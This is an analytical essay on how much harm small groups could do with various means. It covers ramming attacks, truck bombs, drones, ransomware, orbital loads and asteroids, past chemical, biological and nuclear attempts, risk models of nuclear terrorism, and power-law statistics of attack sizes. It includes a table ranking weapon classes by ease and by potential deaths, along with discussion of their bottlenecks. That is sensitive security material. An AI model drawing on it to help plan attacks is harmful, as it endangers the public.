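ISIS has encouraged its supporters to drive vehicles into crowds, but no such attack has exceeded the death toll in Nice in the ten years since. A vehicle can hit only the people in its path, and they scatter once they realise what is happening. Ten years is a short record, but it suggests that ramming attacks, though frequent and deadly, do not lead to catastrophe.

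The 19 hijackers of 11 September killed about 157 people each, less than twice as many as the driver in Nice. Their total was far higher because there were more of them and because they flew large, fuel-laden aircraft into some of the biggest buildings in the world. They also relied on surprise, since earlier hijackers had usually wanted to bargain and crews had learned to cooperate. On the fourth plane, United Airlines Flight 93, passengers learned by telephone about the other planes and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field in Pennsylvania. Airlines later reinforced their cockpit doors. Nobody has repeated the attack in 25 years, and its death toll is a poor guide to what the same method could do now that crews and passengers know about it.

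All these attackers died or expected to die. This has probably limited the number of such attacks, because many people who would otherwise carry one out are unwilling to die.

### Explosives and dangerous cargo

An attacker has to bring a bomb close to its victims, and a truck can carry a much larger bomb than a person can. A truck bomb in Mogadishu killed hundreds of people even though it never reached its probable target, a compound that housed international agencies and troops. It went off in a busy district while the driver was trying to escape from security officials.

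Cheap transport also makes it harder to control supplies. One country's import rules can do little if its neighbours sell the same goods freely. Nigeria strictly regulates imports of civilian drones, yet jihadists there attacked an army base with several armed ones in January 2026. The jihadists get drones through smuggling networks that cross porous borders, the researcher Malik Samuel says in La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026).

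Companies already store and move dangerous fuels and industrial chemicals in or near cities, in quantities that no small group could produce. On 4 August 2020, about 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, which farmers use as fertiliser, exploded in the port of Beirut after officials had left it in a warehouse for years. The explosion killed more than 200 people and injured thousands.

An explosion's energy is only a rough guide to how deadly it will be. Most estimates put the Beirut explosion between half a kiloton of TNT and a little over one kiloton. The Hiroshima bomb, at about 15 kilotons, released perhaps 15 to 30 times as much energy but killed more than 600 times as many people. It exploded in the air above the middle of a city and produced intense heat and radiation as well as a blast, while the Beirut explosion happened on the waterfront, with the sea on one side.

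The Beirut explosion is evidence of the damage that large stores of dangerous material can do, but it is much weaker evidence about terrorism, because no well-documented attack on such a store or shipment has had a similar toll. Limits on how much material a company may keep near homes reduce the danger from both accidents and attacks, and a government can impose them without guessing anyone's intentions.

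### What drones have done

The best-known example of what cheap drones can do was a state operation. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine sent 117 drones against airbases deep inside Russia and said that it had damaged or destroyed 41 aircraft, according to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025). *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) puts the number destroyed at about a dozen, including 11 strategic bombers, or roughly one aircraft for every ten drones.

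A small group would struggle to repeat the operation, which Chatham House calls a blueprint for modern warfare. Ukraine's Security Service spent a year and a half preparing the attack and launched the drones from mobile bases on Russian territory. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, imagined another country carrying out a similar attack on the United States. Ukraine's drones targeted parked aircraft, so the operation is poor evidence of how many people such drones could kill.

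Armed groups have nonetheless adopted drones quickly. ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counted fewer than ten armed drone strikes by JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate in West Africa, in 2024 and about 80 in 2025, La Nouvelle Tribune reports. In Colombia, ACLED counted one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry counted 333 in 2025. The two counts for Colombia differ by more than a factor of two, so neither is precise, but both rise steeply.

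Some drone skills have spread from person to person. Samuel says that foreign fighters helped train the jihadists in Nigeria. La Nouvelle Tribune cites a CNN report that about 15 Ukrainian drone specialists are working with Tuareg separatists in northern Mali. In 2024, Ukraine denied any involvement in Mali. The separatists have coordinated attacks with JNIM, and analysts think the two groups may have shared know-how, though no source directly links JNIM to Ukrainian training.

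Most of these attacks kill few people or none. *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels, 2021-2025* (Doctor, Cubukcu and colleagues, 2026) counted 221 attacks in Mexico by cartels and other criminal groups. Only 27 of them were fatal, and they killed 77 people, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of the report (2026). At that rate of about one death for every three attacks, it would take about 287,000 attacks to kill 100,000 people. The rate is low partly because the cartels often use drones against rivals and local defence forces, and a group that aimed at crowds would kill more people per attack.

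### What limits the harm from each drone

A small commercial drone can lift only a small load, so it threatens only people near where the load lands. As with bombs, doubling the harm takes about twice as many drones, and someone has to buy, prepare and direct each one.

Defences reduce the harm further. On the night of 13–14 May 2026 Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles at Ukrainian cities, far more than any small group could assemble. The attack killed 27 civilians, 24 of them in an apartment building in Kyiv hit by a missile. But Ukrainians have had years of practice at shooting down drones and taking shelter, and people elsewhere would be less prepared.

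In Sudan, where civilians have much less protection, drones killed at least 880 of them in the first four months of 2026, according to UN Geneva's *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (2026). Drones caused more than 80% of the war's civilian deaths in that period. By the end of May, they had killed more than 1,000 civilians, according to Magdy's *Drone strikes have killed more than 1,000 civilians in Sudan this year* (2026).

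A local official quoted by RTÉ said the attack on Kalogi in December 2025 consisted of three strikes, which hit a kindergarten, a hospital and people trying to rescue the children. He blamed the RSF and an allied rebel movement. The head of the World Health Organization put the toll at 114, including 63 children, according to UN News' *Sudan* (2025). Sudan's regular army has carried out similar attacks. In October 2026 a Sudanese rights group accused it of killing more than 100 people at a market in Nyala, a city under RSF control, according to Arab News' *More than 100 people killed in Sudanese army drone attack on market*. Both sides have the resources to keep launching drones month after month. A few people with the same drones could perhaps carry out one such attack, but they could hardly sustain a campaign.

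AI could relax one of these limits, because a drone that steers itself doesn't need a trained pilot. According to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, said in October 2026 that his officers had found suspects using AI to improve their reconnaissance and means of attack, including with AI-enabled drones. He did not say how many suspects there were or how far they had got. If one person could direct hundreds of drones, an attack would need fewer accomplices, but that person would still have to obtain the drones, and each would carry no more than before.

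Drones also let the operator stay at a distance, which may be the more important change. Someone who attacks with a drone can survive, escape and try again, which could attract people who would never join a suicide attack. This makes frequent attacks with modest casualties more likely but does little to make a catastrophic one possible.

### Malicious software and the difference between cost and deaths

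Unlike drones, self-copying software does not require another machine for each new target. On 12 May 2017 a ransomware program called WannaCry locked computers around the world and demanded payment to unlock them. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the program, which stopped it from locking more machines.

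Britain's National Health Service had to cancel an estimated 19,000 or more appointments within a week, although it was not a specific target, according to the ICO, the country's data protection regulator. Researchers at Imperial College London later found no rise in deaths at the affected hospitals, but they considered mortality a crude measure of the harm to patients.

The following month another program, NotPetya, spread from Ukraine. The security company ESET estimated that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine, but ports closed worldwide and the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that the White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history" and put the total damage in the billions of dollars. California's AI law counts $1 billion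 of damage as catastrophic, and NotPetya caused harm on that scale with no confirmed deaths.

Neither WannaCry nor NotPetya came from a small group. The British and American governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, as ITPro's *NHS ransomware* (2017) recounts, and Russia's military for NotPetya. But both programs hit organisations that their makers had no particular reason to attack, and a criminal who released a similar program would have just as little control over where it spread.

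Criminals usually attack one organisation at a time, because they want to be paid. U.S. Intelligence Community analysts reported in March 2026 that ransomware groups were shifting to faster, more numerous attacks, which gives defenders less time to notice and contain them. They also described a hacking group with links to Iran that claimed to have erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company that month. If the claim is true, one company lost about as many machines as WannaCry affected worldwide. Because the group has ties to a state, its attack may not show what independent criminals can do.

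Cyberattacks can kill patients by delaying their treatment. In 2024 ransomware disabled Synnovis, a company that tests blood for hospitals in London, and a patient died. The hospital trust said a long wait for a test result was one of several factors that contributed to the death. Researchers at the University of Minnesota compared American hospitals before and after ransomware attacks and estimated that the attacks killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. Such deaths rarely appear in lists of attacks because nobody can say for certain which patients would otherwise have lived. Malicious software has therefore caused more deaths than the one in the table, but on this evidence still far fewer than truck bombs have.

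The public evidence from 2026 that AI is helping attackers consists largely of official statements. McCallum said that AI was "already supercharging" the contest between attackers and defenders, but CNA's report of his remarks includes no figures for how much either side had gained. AI systems have also broken into real companies' networks during tests. This is evidence of technical ability, but no criminal was directing them. None of this establishes that AI-assisted attacks have caused more deaths.

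To kill very many people, a cyberattack would probably have to cut off something essential, such as electricity or clean water, for longer than people could cope without it. In October 2026 a drone strike on a power substation left large parts of Khartoum without electricity for more than 12 hours. Arab News reported that hospitals had to rely on generators and water ran short. An attacker who caused the same outage with software would not have to be in the country, but engineers can often restart equipment that is still intact. A catastrophe would require damage over a much wider area that engineers could not repair for weeks, and no attack by criminals has come close to that.

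### Cheap rockets and asteroids

The price of reaching orbit has fallen, and anything in orbit moves extremely fast. This might seem to give a small group a weapon of mass destruction for the price of a launch. The energy of a moving object is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. For 100 tonnes, about as much as the very largest rockets can lift, at 8 kilometres per second, it is

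½ × 100,000 kg × (8,000 m/s)² = 3.2 × 10¹² joules.

A kiloton of TNT releases 4.184 × 10¹² joules, so the load carries the equivalent of about 0.76 kilotons. That is closer to the Beirut explosion than to the Hiroshima bomb, which released about twenty times as much energy as the load carries. The figure is an upper limit on the energy that would reach the ground, because the atmosphere would slow the load, heat it and probably break it up first.

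A rocket that can lift 100 tonnes weighs thousands of tonnes at launch, nearly all of it fuel and oxidiser, and only a few states and companies can build one. A group that bought a launch would have to deceive the launch company and the government that licensed the flight, and other countries' satellites would detect the launch.

U.S. Intelligence Community analysts expect cheaper launches and satellites to help non-state actors threaten military operations, expose secret intelligence work, traffic drugs and support terrorism. The only weapon of mass destruction they describe in connection with orbit is a state project, a Russian satellite meant to carry a nuclear weapon for use against other satellites.

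An asteroid 160 metres across, arriving at 20 kilometres per second, would release around 200 megatons of energy, more than ten thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone able to push asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it.

So far, people can change an asteroid's path only slightly. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid of about that size, in a test that cost more than $300 million. The impact changed the asteroid's speed by less than 3 millimetres per second. For an asteroid travelling alone, the same push would add up to about 850 kilometres in ten years, or perhaps three times that once the effects of its orbit are included. Both distances are less than the Earth's radius of about 6,400 kilometres. To turn an asteroid into a weapon, a state would need one that was already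 going to pass close by and a much larger space programme than the one that hit Dimorphos. It would also need years in which astronomers in other countries either failed to notice the change in the asteroid's path or could do nothing about it.

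## Attempts by groups to use chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

Terrorists have rarely tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks between 1970 and 2019, and only 38 involved biological weapons. Most of what researchers know about the obstacles to CBRN attacks comes from five cases.

| Who | Means | Deaths | Injured |
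| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rajneeshee commune, Oregon, 1984 | Food-poisoning bacteria | 0 | 751 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1990–1995 | Anthrax and a bacterial toxin | None known | None known |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1994–1995 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 22 | Thousands |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | Anthrax spores | 5 | 17 |
| Al-Qaeda's central programmes, to 2001 | Research on several weapons | 0 | 0 |
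| Islamic State, Iraq and Syria, 2014–2017 | Chlorine and mustard agent | Few | Hundreds or more |

### A commune, a sect and a letter-writer

The Rajneeshees, followers of an Indian guru, had settled in rural Oregon. In 1984 some of them contaminated restaurant salad bars in the nearby town of The Dalles to test a plan to keep local people from voting in a county election. The group had its own clinic, run by a nurse, so it had more skill than most small groups. The attack made 751 people ill and sent 45 of them to hospital. Nobody died, mainly because the attackers intended only to make voters ill.

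Health officials at first blamed the outbreak on poor hygiene among restaurant workers. They learned that it was deliberate a year later, after the guru fell out with his deputies and publicly accused them. Lists of biological attacks may therefore be missing some small ones.

Aum Shinrikyo had much greater ambitions and far more money. It had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, including graduates in chemistry, physics and medicine. Estimates of its wealth range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about a billion. The sect tried several times to spread disease or toxin in and around Tokyo, but these attempts are not known to have hurt anyone. According to *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, by the counterterrorism consultant Sara Harmouch (2025), the sect failed to produce virulent strains or a reliable way to deliver them, and turned to chemicals.

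Its chemists did better, but fell far short of its leaders' plans. They built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but it leaked and never worked properly. A smaller batch of sarin killed eight people in Matsumoto in June 1994. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people (including one who died of her injuries 25 years later) and sending more than 5,000 to hospitals, many of them frightened but unhurt. The leaders were expecting a police raid, so the chemists had made this batch in a hurry. It was impure, and the attackers had only a primitive way of releasing it.

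The sarin programme appears to have cost about $30 million, according to an estimate that the political scientist John Mueller quotes in a chapter for the Cato Institute. That is about $1.4 million for each person killed, compared with roughly $170 for the attacks of 11 September.

The American anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. A letter exposes only people who handle it, are in the same building, or receive mail sorted on the same machine, and doctors could give antibiotics to everyone who might have breathed in spores. The sender also wrote in the letters what they contained or told readers to take medicine, which suggests that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible.

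If the Justice Department was right that Bruce Ivins sent the letters, the attacker already had what Aum had tried for years to acquire without success. But Ivins killed himself in 2008, before any trial, and a 2011 National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

American forces who entered Afghanistan in late 2001 found al-Qaeda laboratories, plans for chemical weapons and videotapes of experiments with poison gas. Harmouch also describes al-Qaeda's meetings with retired Pakistani nuclear scientists and a biological project under Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain who had trained in the United States. The project had not produced a usable weapon by the time of the invasion. In 2006 and 2007, al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq carried out chlorine bombings that made hundreds of people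 ill. Several other plots by affiliates and followers, including a plan for a large chemical attack in Jordan in 2004, ended in arrests.

Harmouch and Mueller disagree about how serious al-Qaeda's efforts were. Harmouch reports that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s and that a test in Cyprus showed it was genuine. Mueller says the story seems to come from a defector who had stolen $110,000 from the organisation. He adds that the supposed buyer and a Sudanese intelligence agent, who were both in a position to know, said the deal never happened, and that files on a captured al-Qaeda computer showed only $2,000 to $4,000 set aside for weapons of mass destruction. The computer may not have held the whole budget, but even a hundred times that sum would be a small fraction of what Aum spent on sarin.

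Harmouch and Mueller also disagree about why al-Qaeda never successfully attacked the United States with such weapons. Harmouch thinks the group wanted them badly but was stopped by American intelligence and military pressure, in which case the danger should return when the pressure eases. Mueller thinks Osama bin Laden had little interest in them and effectively blocked the work by refusing to fund it. If so, easing the pressure would matter much less. The public evidence from before 2001 fits either account. The two are even harder to tell apart after that, because a group in hiding would leave a similar record to one that had no interest.

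Islamic State had advantages that no other terrorist group has had. From 2014 it governed millions of people and held the Iraqi city of Mosul, including its university laboratories. It recruited scientists, at least one of whom had worked in Saddam Hussein's weapons programme. It used chlorine and a crude mustard agent dozens of times, mostly in shells and rockets fired at soldiers and towns. A 2016 attack on the Iraqi town of Taza injured hundreds of people but killed very few.

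Islamic State's mustard agent was of poor quality, and most of it never reached anyone. Air strikes and raids killed or captured the programme's leading specialists, and the group lost Mosul in 2017. Even before then, its fighters killed far more people with guns and ordinary bombs, so its commanders had little reason to spend more on chemical weapons.

### The sceptical explanation

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, interviewed former weapons scientists for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). She argues that the hardest part of such a programme is getting specialists to work together. They have to share their failures, teach each other and stay in the same team for years, and the tacit knowledge Tucker describes is lost whenever they cannot. Secrecy makes this harder, because if a group separates its members into cells so that a captured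 one cannot betray the rest, its microbiologist cannot learn what its engineer got wrong.

Aum fits this account closely. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, gave technical posts to people he trusted, switched projects on impulse and expected quick results. The sect had bought good equipment and could read the same journals as everyone else, so it lacked neither money nor published information.

Kathleen Vogel takes a different approach but reaches a similar view. In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), she criticises analysts who assume that anyone can use each new laboratory technique. In one of her cases, a team of American scientists assembled a virus from synthetic DNA in 2002. Newspapers presented the work as a recipe for terrorists, but Vogel found that it depended on hands-on skill that the published article did not convey.

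Terrorists can also choose simpler weapons. Mueller recounts that an al-Qaeda memo from a laptop seized in 2004 advised members to "make use of that which is available" and not to despair over weapons beyond their reach. This preference makes the other two explanations harder to test, because groups that never try to make the more complex weapons provide no evidence of how difficult it is. If biological or chemical weapons became cheaper and more reliable, the same practical outlook would lead terrorists to favour them.

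Covid-19 showed terrorists what a contagious disease can do and how little anyone can control whom it infects. This probably deterred most groups from using contagious diseases as weapons and encouraged only a few, such as apocalyptic sects and the far-right "accelerationists" who want to hasten society's collapse. The pandemic probably did little to improve terrorists' ability to carry out such attacks. More people learned to handle viruses safely and make vaccines, but that training does not include making or spreading a weapon. New laboratories may be a greater concern, because each employs people who could misuse their access.

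Specialists still disagree about how high the barriers are. At a 2022 workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Assessing and Improving Strategies for Preventing, Countering, and Responding* (2023), some participants said that no terrorist group had ever created a biological weapon, and that the popular belief that doing so is easy is misinformation. The first claim is true only if a weapon has to be able to kill, since the Rajneeshees made 751 people ill. Participants discussed telling the public more about the difficulty, partly to discourage terrorists from trying. Other participants thought it was less difficult.

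### Whether the barriers are eroding

A few failures can't rule out a later success. Suppose that five groups have made serious attempts at mass killing with these weapons and that all of them failed. If each had a 45% chance of succeeding, all five would still fail about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). By the usual statistical standard, such a record alone cannot exclude a success rate as high as 45%. The sceptics' case for a much lower rate therefore depends on their explanation of why the groups failed, and on that explanation applying to the next group too.

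Harmouch argues that it no longer holds for al-Qaeda because of three changes. The group has safe havens again, and the United Nations reported in 2024 that it had as many as eight new training camps in Afghanistan. The United States sees less of what happens there, as its intelligence chief acknowledged in 2023. Technologies that only state programmes used to have, such as gene editing and machines that make DNA, are now on sale, and some gene-editing kits cost less than $150. She adds that AI models can produce step-by-step instructions. Senior al-Qaeda figures have continued to write that the group should acquire weapons of mass destruction, in books it published in 2022 and 2023.

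The evidence for the first two changes is fairly good, but Harmouch's evidence for the third shows that tools are cheaper, not that terrorists can use them. Aum could afford whatever it wanted, so lower prices would not have removed its main difficulty. Harmouch writes that even people with modest training can now design pathogens, but that is much harder than the simple changes a hobbyist might make to a harmless microbe. Trials that put novices in real laboratories are a better test of how much the required skill has fallen.

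Some of her other evidence is weaker. In December 2022 British officers found uranium in a shipment of scrap metal at Heathrow Airport. Nobody has linked it to any group, and Harmouch relies on a former army officer's remark that it looked like al-Qaeda's work. She cites a hospital in Somalia because al-Shabaab could in principle hide chemical work there. She also cites al-Qaeda's boasts about its progress in nuclear research, which the group has every reason to exaggerate. Harmouch, who runs a consultancy that advises governments on such threats, accepts that direct evidence of active chemical or biological weapons work remains limited. Her article gives good reason to watch al-Qaeda more closely, but it does not establish that the group is close to having such a weapon.

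### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which means uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is unsuitable because less than 1% of its atoms are the kind that split easily. Raising that share enough for a weapon takes an industrial plant, and making plutonium takes a reactor and a chemical plant to extract it. No terrorist group has these facilities, so a group that wanted a bomb would have to steal the material, buy it or persuade a state to hand it over.

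At the start of 2025, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). The total is a poor guide to the danger, because thieves need only one building and will look for the one with the worst guards. Matthew Bunn, a Harvard nuclear security specialist, points out in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006) that a building with enough material for a thousand bombs is hardly more of a risk than one with enough for ten.

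Fewer countries now have material that a group could use in a nuclear weapon. Over the past two decades, 25 countries have removed all their highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material*. About 20 countries still have a kilogram or more of weapons-usable material, half as many as in 2005, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Security*.

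The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps a database of incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material went missing or turned up where it shouldn't be. It recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to the end of 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Only 359 of these, about 8%, probably involved trafficking or malicious use. In another 24% the intent was unclear, and the rest mostly resulted from carelessness, such as throwing out a radioactive source with scrap metal. About 14% of all incidents involved nuclear material, much of which would be useless for a bomb. Most seizures of weapons-usable material have been of a few grams, and the last one measured in kilograms was in 1994.

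The number of reported incidents rose from 147 in 2024 to 236 in 2025. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the IAEA attributes the increase to countries submitting older cases late. The average since 2007 has been about 180 a year.

These figures cover only what governments found and chose to report, and just 34 of the 145 participating countries reported anything in 2025. The known cases suggest that buyers and sellers have great trouble finding each other. According to the Cato Institute chapter, known thefts of highly enriched uranium total less than 16 pounds (about 7 kilograms), far too little for a crude bomb, and none of the thieves had a buyer waiting. The only demand seems to have come from government agents posing as customers. Bunn accepts this but warns of selection bias, since police are least likely to catch competent thieves who already have a buyer.

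Experts also disagree about whether a small group with enough nuclear material could build a bomb. Bunn cites a 1977 American government study which concluded that such a group could potentially build a crude one, while Mueller cites two Swiss government physicists who thought this hardly possible for any group without state support.

### Bunn's model and Mueller's

Bunn and Mueller have both tried to put a number on the risk. Bunn starts with two groups capable of nuclear terrorism, each with a 30% chance of making a serious attempt to get a weapon or material in any year. That gives 0.6 attempts a year. An attempt can take one of four routes:

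| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% |
| Gift or sale by a state | 20% | 5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 20% chance that an attempt obtains what it is after. (Bunn's printed sum has 0.5 for the last figure, but his list of assumptions and his result both require 0.05.) He then assumes a 40% chance that the group can turn what it has into a working bomb, and a 70% chance that it can deliver and detonate it. So the chance that a single attempt ends in a nuclear explosion is

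0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.056.

With 0.6 attempts a year, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6, or 3.4%, and the ten-year risk is 29%. Bunn presents this as one plausible example and invites readers to use their own numbers. Halving both the chance that each route succeeds and the chance that the group can make a working bomb would reduce the ten-year risk to 8%.

Mueller counts 20 hurdles between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. They include bribing insiders who might inform on the group, moving the material while police search for it, keeping a team of specialists secret for months and producing a bomb that works. If a group has a 50% chance at each hurdle, its chance of clearing all 20 is about one in a million. If its chance at each is one in three, its chance of clearing them all is about one in 3.5 billion.

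Both men multiply probabilities, and they agree on some of the inputs. For example, both think a state is very unlikely to give terrorists a bomb, because investigators could trace it and the victim would retaliate. Their results differ mostly because they divide up the task differently. Bunn's 5.6% would mean an 87% chance of clearing each hurdle if the task were divided into 20 equal ones. Nobody has data that could show whether 87% or 50% is closer to the truth. The choice greatly affects the result, because any error compounds over 20 hurdles.

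Mueller's method also treats the hurdles as independent, and they probably aren't. A group that has already corrupted a guard, smuggled out the uranium and kept its secret for a year is likely to be unusually capable, so it has a better chance than the average group of clearing the next hurdle. The estimate can also be made as small as anyone likes by dividing the task into more steps and keeping 50% for each. Bunn's three broad stages can lead to an estimate that is too high, because it is easy to assign 40% to "build a bomb" without picturing everything that could go wrong.

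The two decades since Bunn's article provide a rough check on his assumptions. They imply about a 50% chance of no terrorist nuclear explosion in 20 years, so the absence of one is only weak evidence against them. But they also imply about 12 serious attempts and two or three successful acquisitions, with only a 7% chance of no acquisition, and no group is known to have succeeded. This suggests that the example was too pessimistic, unless an acquisition has stayed secret or better security since 2006 has changed the odds. Bunn noted that the known record, three to six attempts in 15 years, would support a lower rate. With that rate and his other figures unchanged, the ten-year risk is between 11% and 21%, and the absence of any known acquisition is much less surprising.

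Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found that the highest published estimate of the probability of nuclear terrorism is about a billion times the lowest. The comparison is a little unfair, though the gap is enormous even after correcting for that. Their low figure, Mueller's one in three billion, is the chance for a single attempt. Their high figure comes from the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison's view that an attack was more likely than not. They treat that as a yearly probability, but Allison was talking about a decade, and 50% in a decade is about 7% a year.

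Downes and Hobbs conclude that any numerical probability is misleading, because there is no series of past cases to count and each estimate only reflects what its author believes. They would keep the models to find out where people disagree. But governments have to decide how much to spend on guarding uranium, and even spending nothing implies a view of the odds. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so a 1% risk per decade would mean an expected loss of $40 billion. Six attempts in a decade, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, would mean an expected loss of about $24 million. Mueller nonetheless accepts that cost-effective precautions may be justified. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) called nuclear terrorism unlikely, because fissile material is so hard to get, but still very dangerous. That seems a better reading of the evidence than either extreme.

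Even a small yearly risk adds up if it persists. In a 2018 NDU Press essay on whether his forecast was wrong, Allison describes the investor Warren Buffett's reasoning that a 10% yearly risk becomes a near certainty over 50 years. At Bunn's 3.4% a year, the probability over 50 years is 82%. Both calculations assume that the yearly risk stays constant, and the removal of material from 25 countries is a reason to think it has fallen.

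### Why a radiological device is mainly disruptive

A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it needs no fissile material. Hospitals, factories and laboratories use radioactive sources in more than 150 countries. The IAEA has recorded 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material since 1993. More than half took place during transport, and in most of those cases nobody has recovered the material. American agents arrested José Padilla in 2002 on suspicion of planning a dirty bomb attack for al-Qaeda, but no terrorist has yet carried one out.

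A device that spreads radioactive material would probably kill few people beyond those near any explosion. Radiation is most harmful to people who stay close to the source for a long time, and as the material spreads over a larger area, each person there receives a smaller dose. People can also reduce their exposure by leaving. The main damage would come from fear and the cost of cleaning up. Instruments can detect radiation at levels far below those that harm anyone, so people would be afraid to live or work in a much larger area than the one that was dangerous.

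A 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia gives some idea of the harm that spreading radioactive material can cause. Scavengers broke open a radiotherapy source that a clinic had abandoned, and friends and relatives passed the glowing powder around. Four people died, about 250 were contaminated, and more than 110,000 queued to be checked for radiation. Workers had to demolish houses and remove soil. Radioactive contamination in the business district of a large city could cost tens of billions of dollars in clean-up and lost trade, even if nobody died.

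### Which weapons are easiest and which could kill the most

The table lists the classes from easiest to hardest for a small group. The last column is a rough judgement, not a calculation.

| Class | Main obstacle | Most deaths in one attack by a non-state actor | Worst plausible harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common poisons and industrial chemicals | Reaching many people at once | Few | Usually tens of deaths |
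| Radiological device | Getting a strong source and handling it | No attack | Few deaths, very high costs |
| Nerve agents | Specialist chemistry and delivery | 14 | Thousands of deaths |
| Non-contagious disease agents | Production and delivery | 5 | Thousands of deaths or more |
| Contagious disease agents | Skill at every stage, and no control afterwards | No deadly attack | Millions of deaths |
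| Nuclear explosive | Fissile material | No attack | Tens of thousands of deaths, perhaps over 100,000 |

Industrial chemicals should be rated higher in the last column if an attacker could release a whole factory's stock. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, but that was an accident at a site with far more poison than any terrorist group has made.

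The order of the last two rows is debatable, since no small group has come close to obtaining either weapon. Only these two classes could plausibly cause more than 100,000 deaths, and the obstacles to them differ. A nuclear weapon requires fissile material, which governments can count, guard and remove, and which they have removed from many places. The obstacle to a contagious weapon is mostly skill, which can't be locked away. If automation or better instruction makes that skill less necessary, contagious weapons could become easier to make while nuclear weapons remain as difficult as before.

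## What the statistics of attack sizes predict

Bunn and Mueller had to guess most of the probabilities in their models because no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb. But terrorists have carried out thousands of deadly attacks with ordinary weapons, and the death tolls follow a regular pattern. Statisticians have used this pattern to estimate how often much larger attacks should happen.

### Heavy tails and power laws

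Adult heights follow a bell curve, so most people are close to the average height and nobody is twice that tall. City populations have a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than a bell curve implies. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) gives the example of the 600 largest American cities, which had an average of about 166,000 inhabitants in 2000. If their sizes had followed a bell curve, the largest would have had about 780,000 people, but New York had 8 million.

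A power law is a heavy-tailed pattern in which multiplying the size by a given number always divides the frequency by the same factor. Terrorist attacks that kill at least 20 people are about 2.6 times as rare as those that kill at least 10, and the same ratio holds between 2,000 and 1,000 deaths. If American heights followed a power law with the present average, 10,000 people would be as tall as a giraffe, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

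Under such a pattern, a few attacks account for much of the harm. Among attacks that kill at least 10 people, the exponent that fits terrorism implies that one in 630 kills 1,000 or more, and that these attacks cause 16% of the deaths.

In the 1940s, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson found that the sizes of wars follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues found the same for the sizes of terrorist attacks since 1968, and the pattern held for different weapons and for rich and poor countries. They concluded that the largest attacks follow the same statistical pattern as the small ones.

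### Was 9/11 a freak event?

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2013), Clauset and Woodard used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. Each entry covers one target in one place on one day, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 take up three entries. They removed the largest of these, New York with 2,749 deaths, before fitting their curves. The largest remaining attack was the 2007 truck bombing of Yazidi communities in Iraq, with about 500 deaths in this database.

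A power law fits large attacks better than small ones, so the first step was to decide where the tail begins. A program tried different minimum sizes and chose 10 deaths, where the curve came closest to the data. The best-fitting exponent was 2.4.

To measure how much the answer depends on chance, they then drew 13,274 attacks at random from the list, putting each one back every time, so some came up several times and others never. They refitted the curve to this sample, calculated the chance of at least one attack as large as the one in New York, and repeated this 10,000 times. They also tried two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, which fall faster for very large attacks but fit the data about as well.

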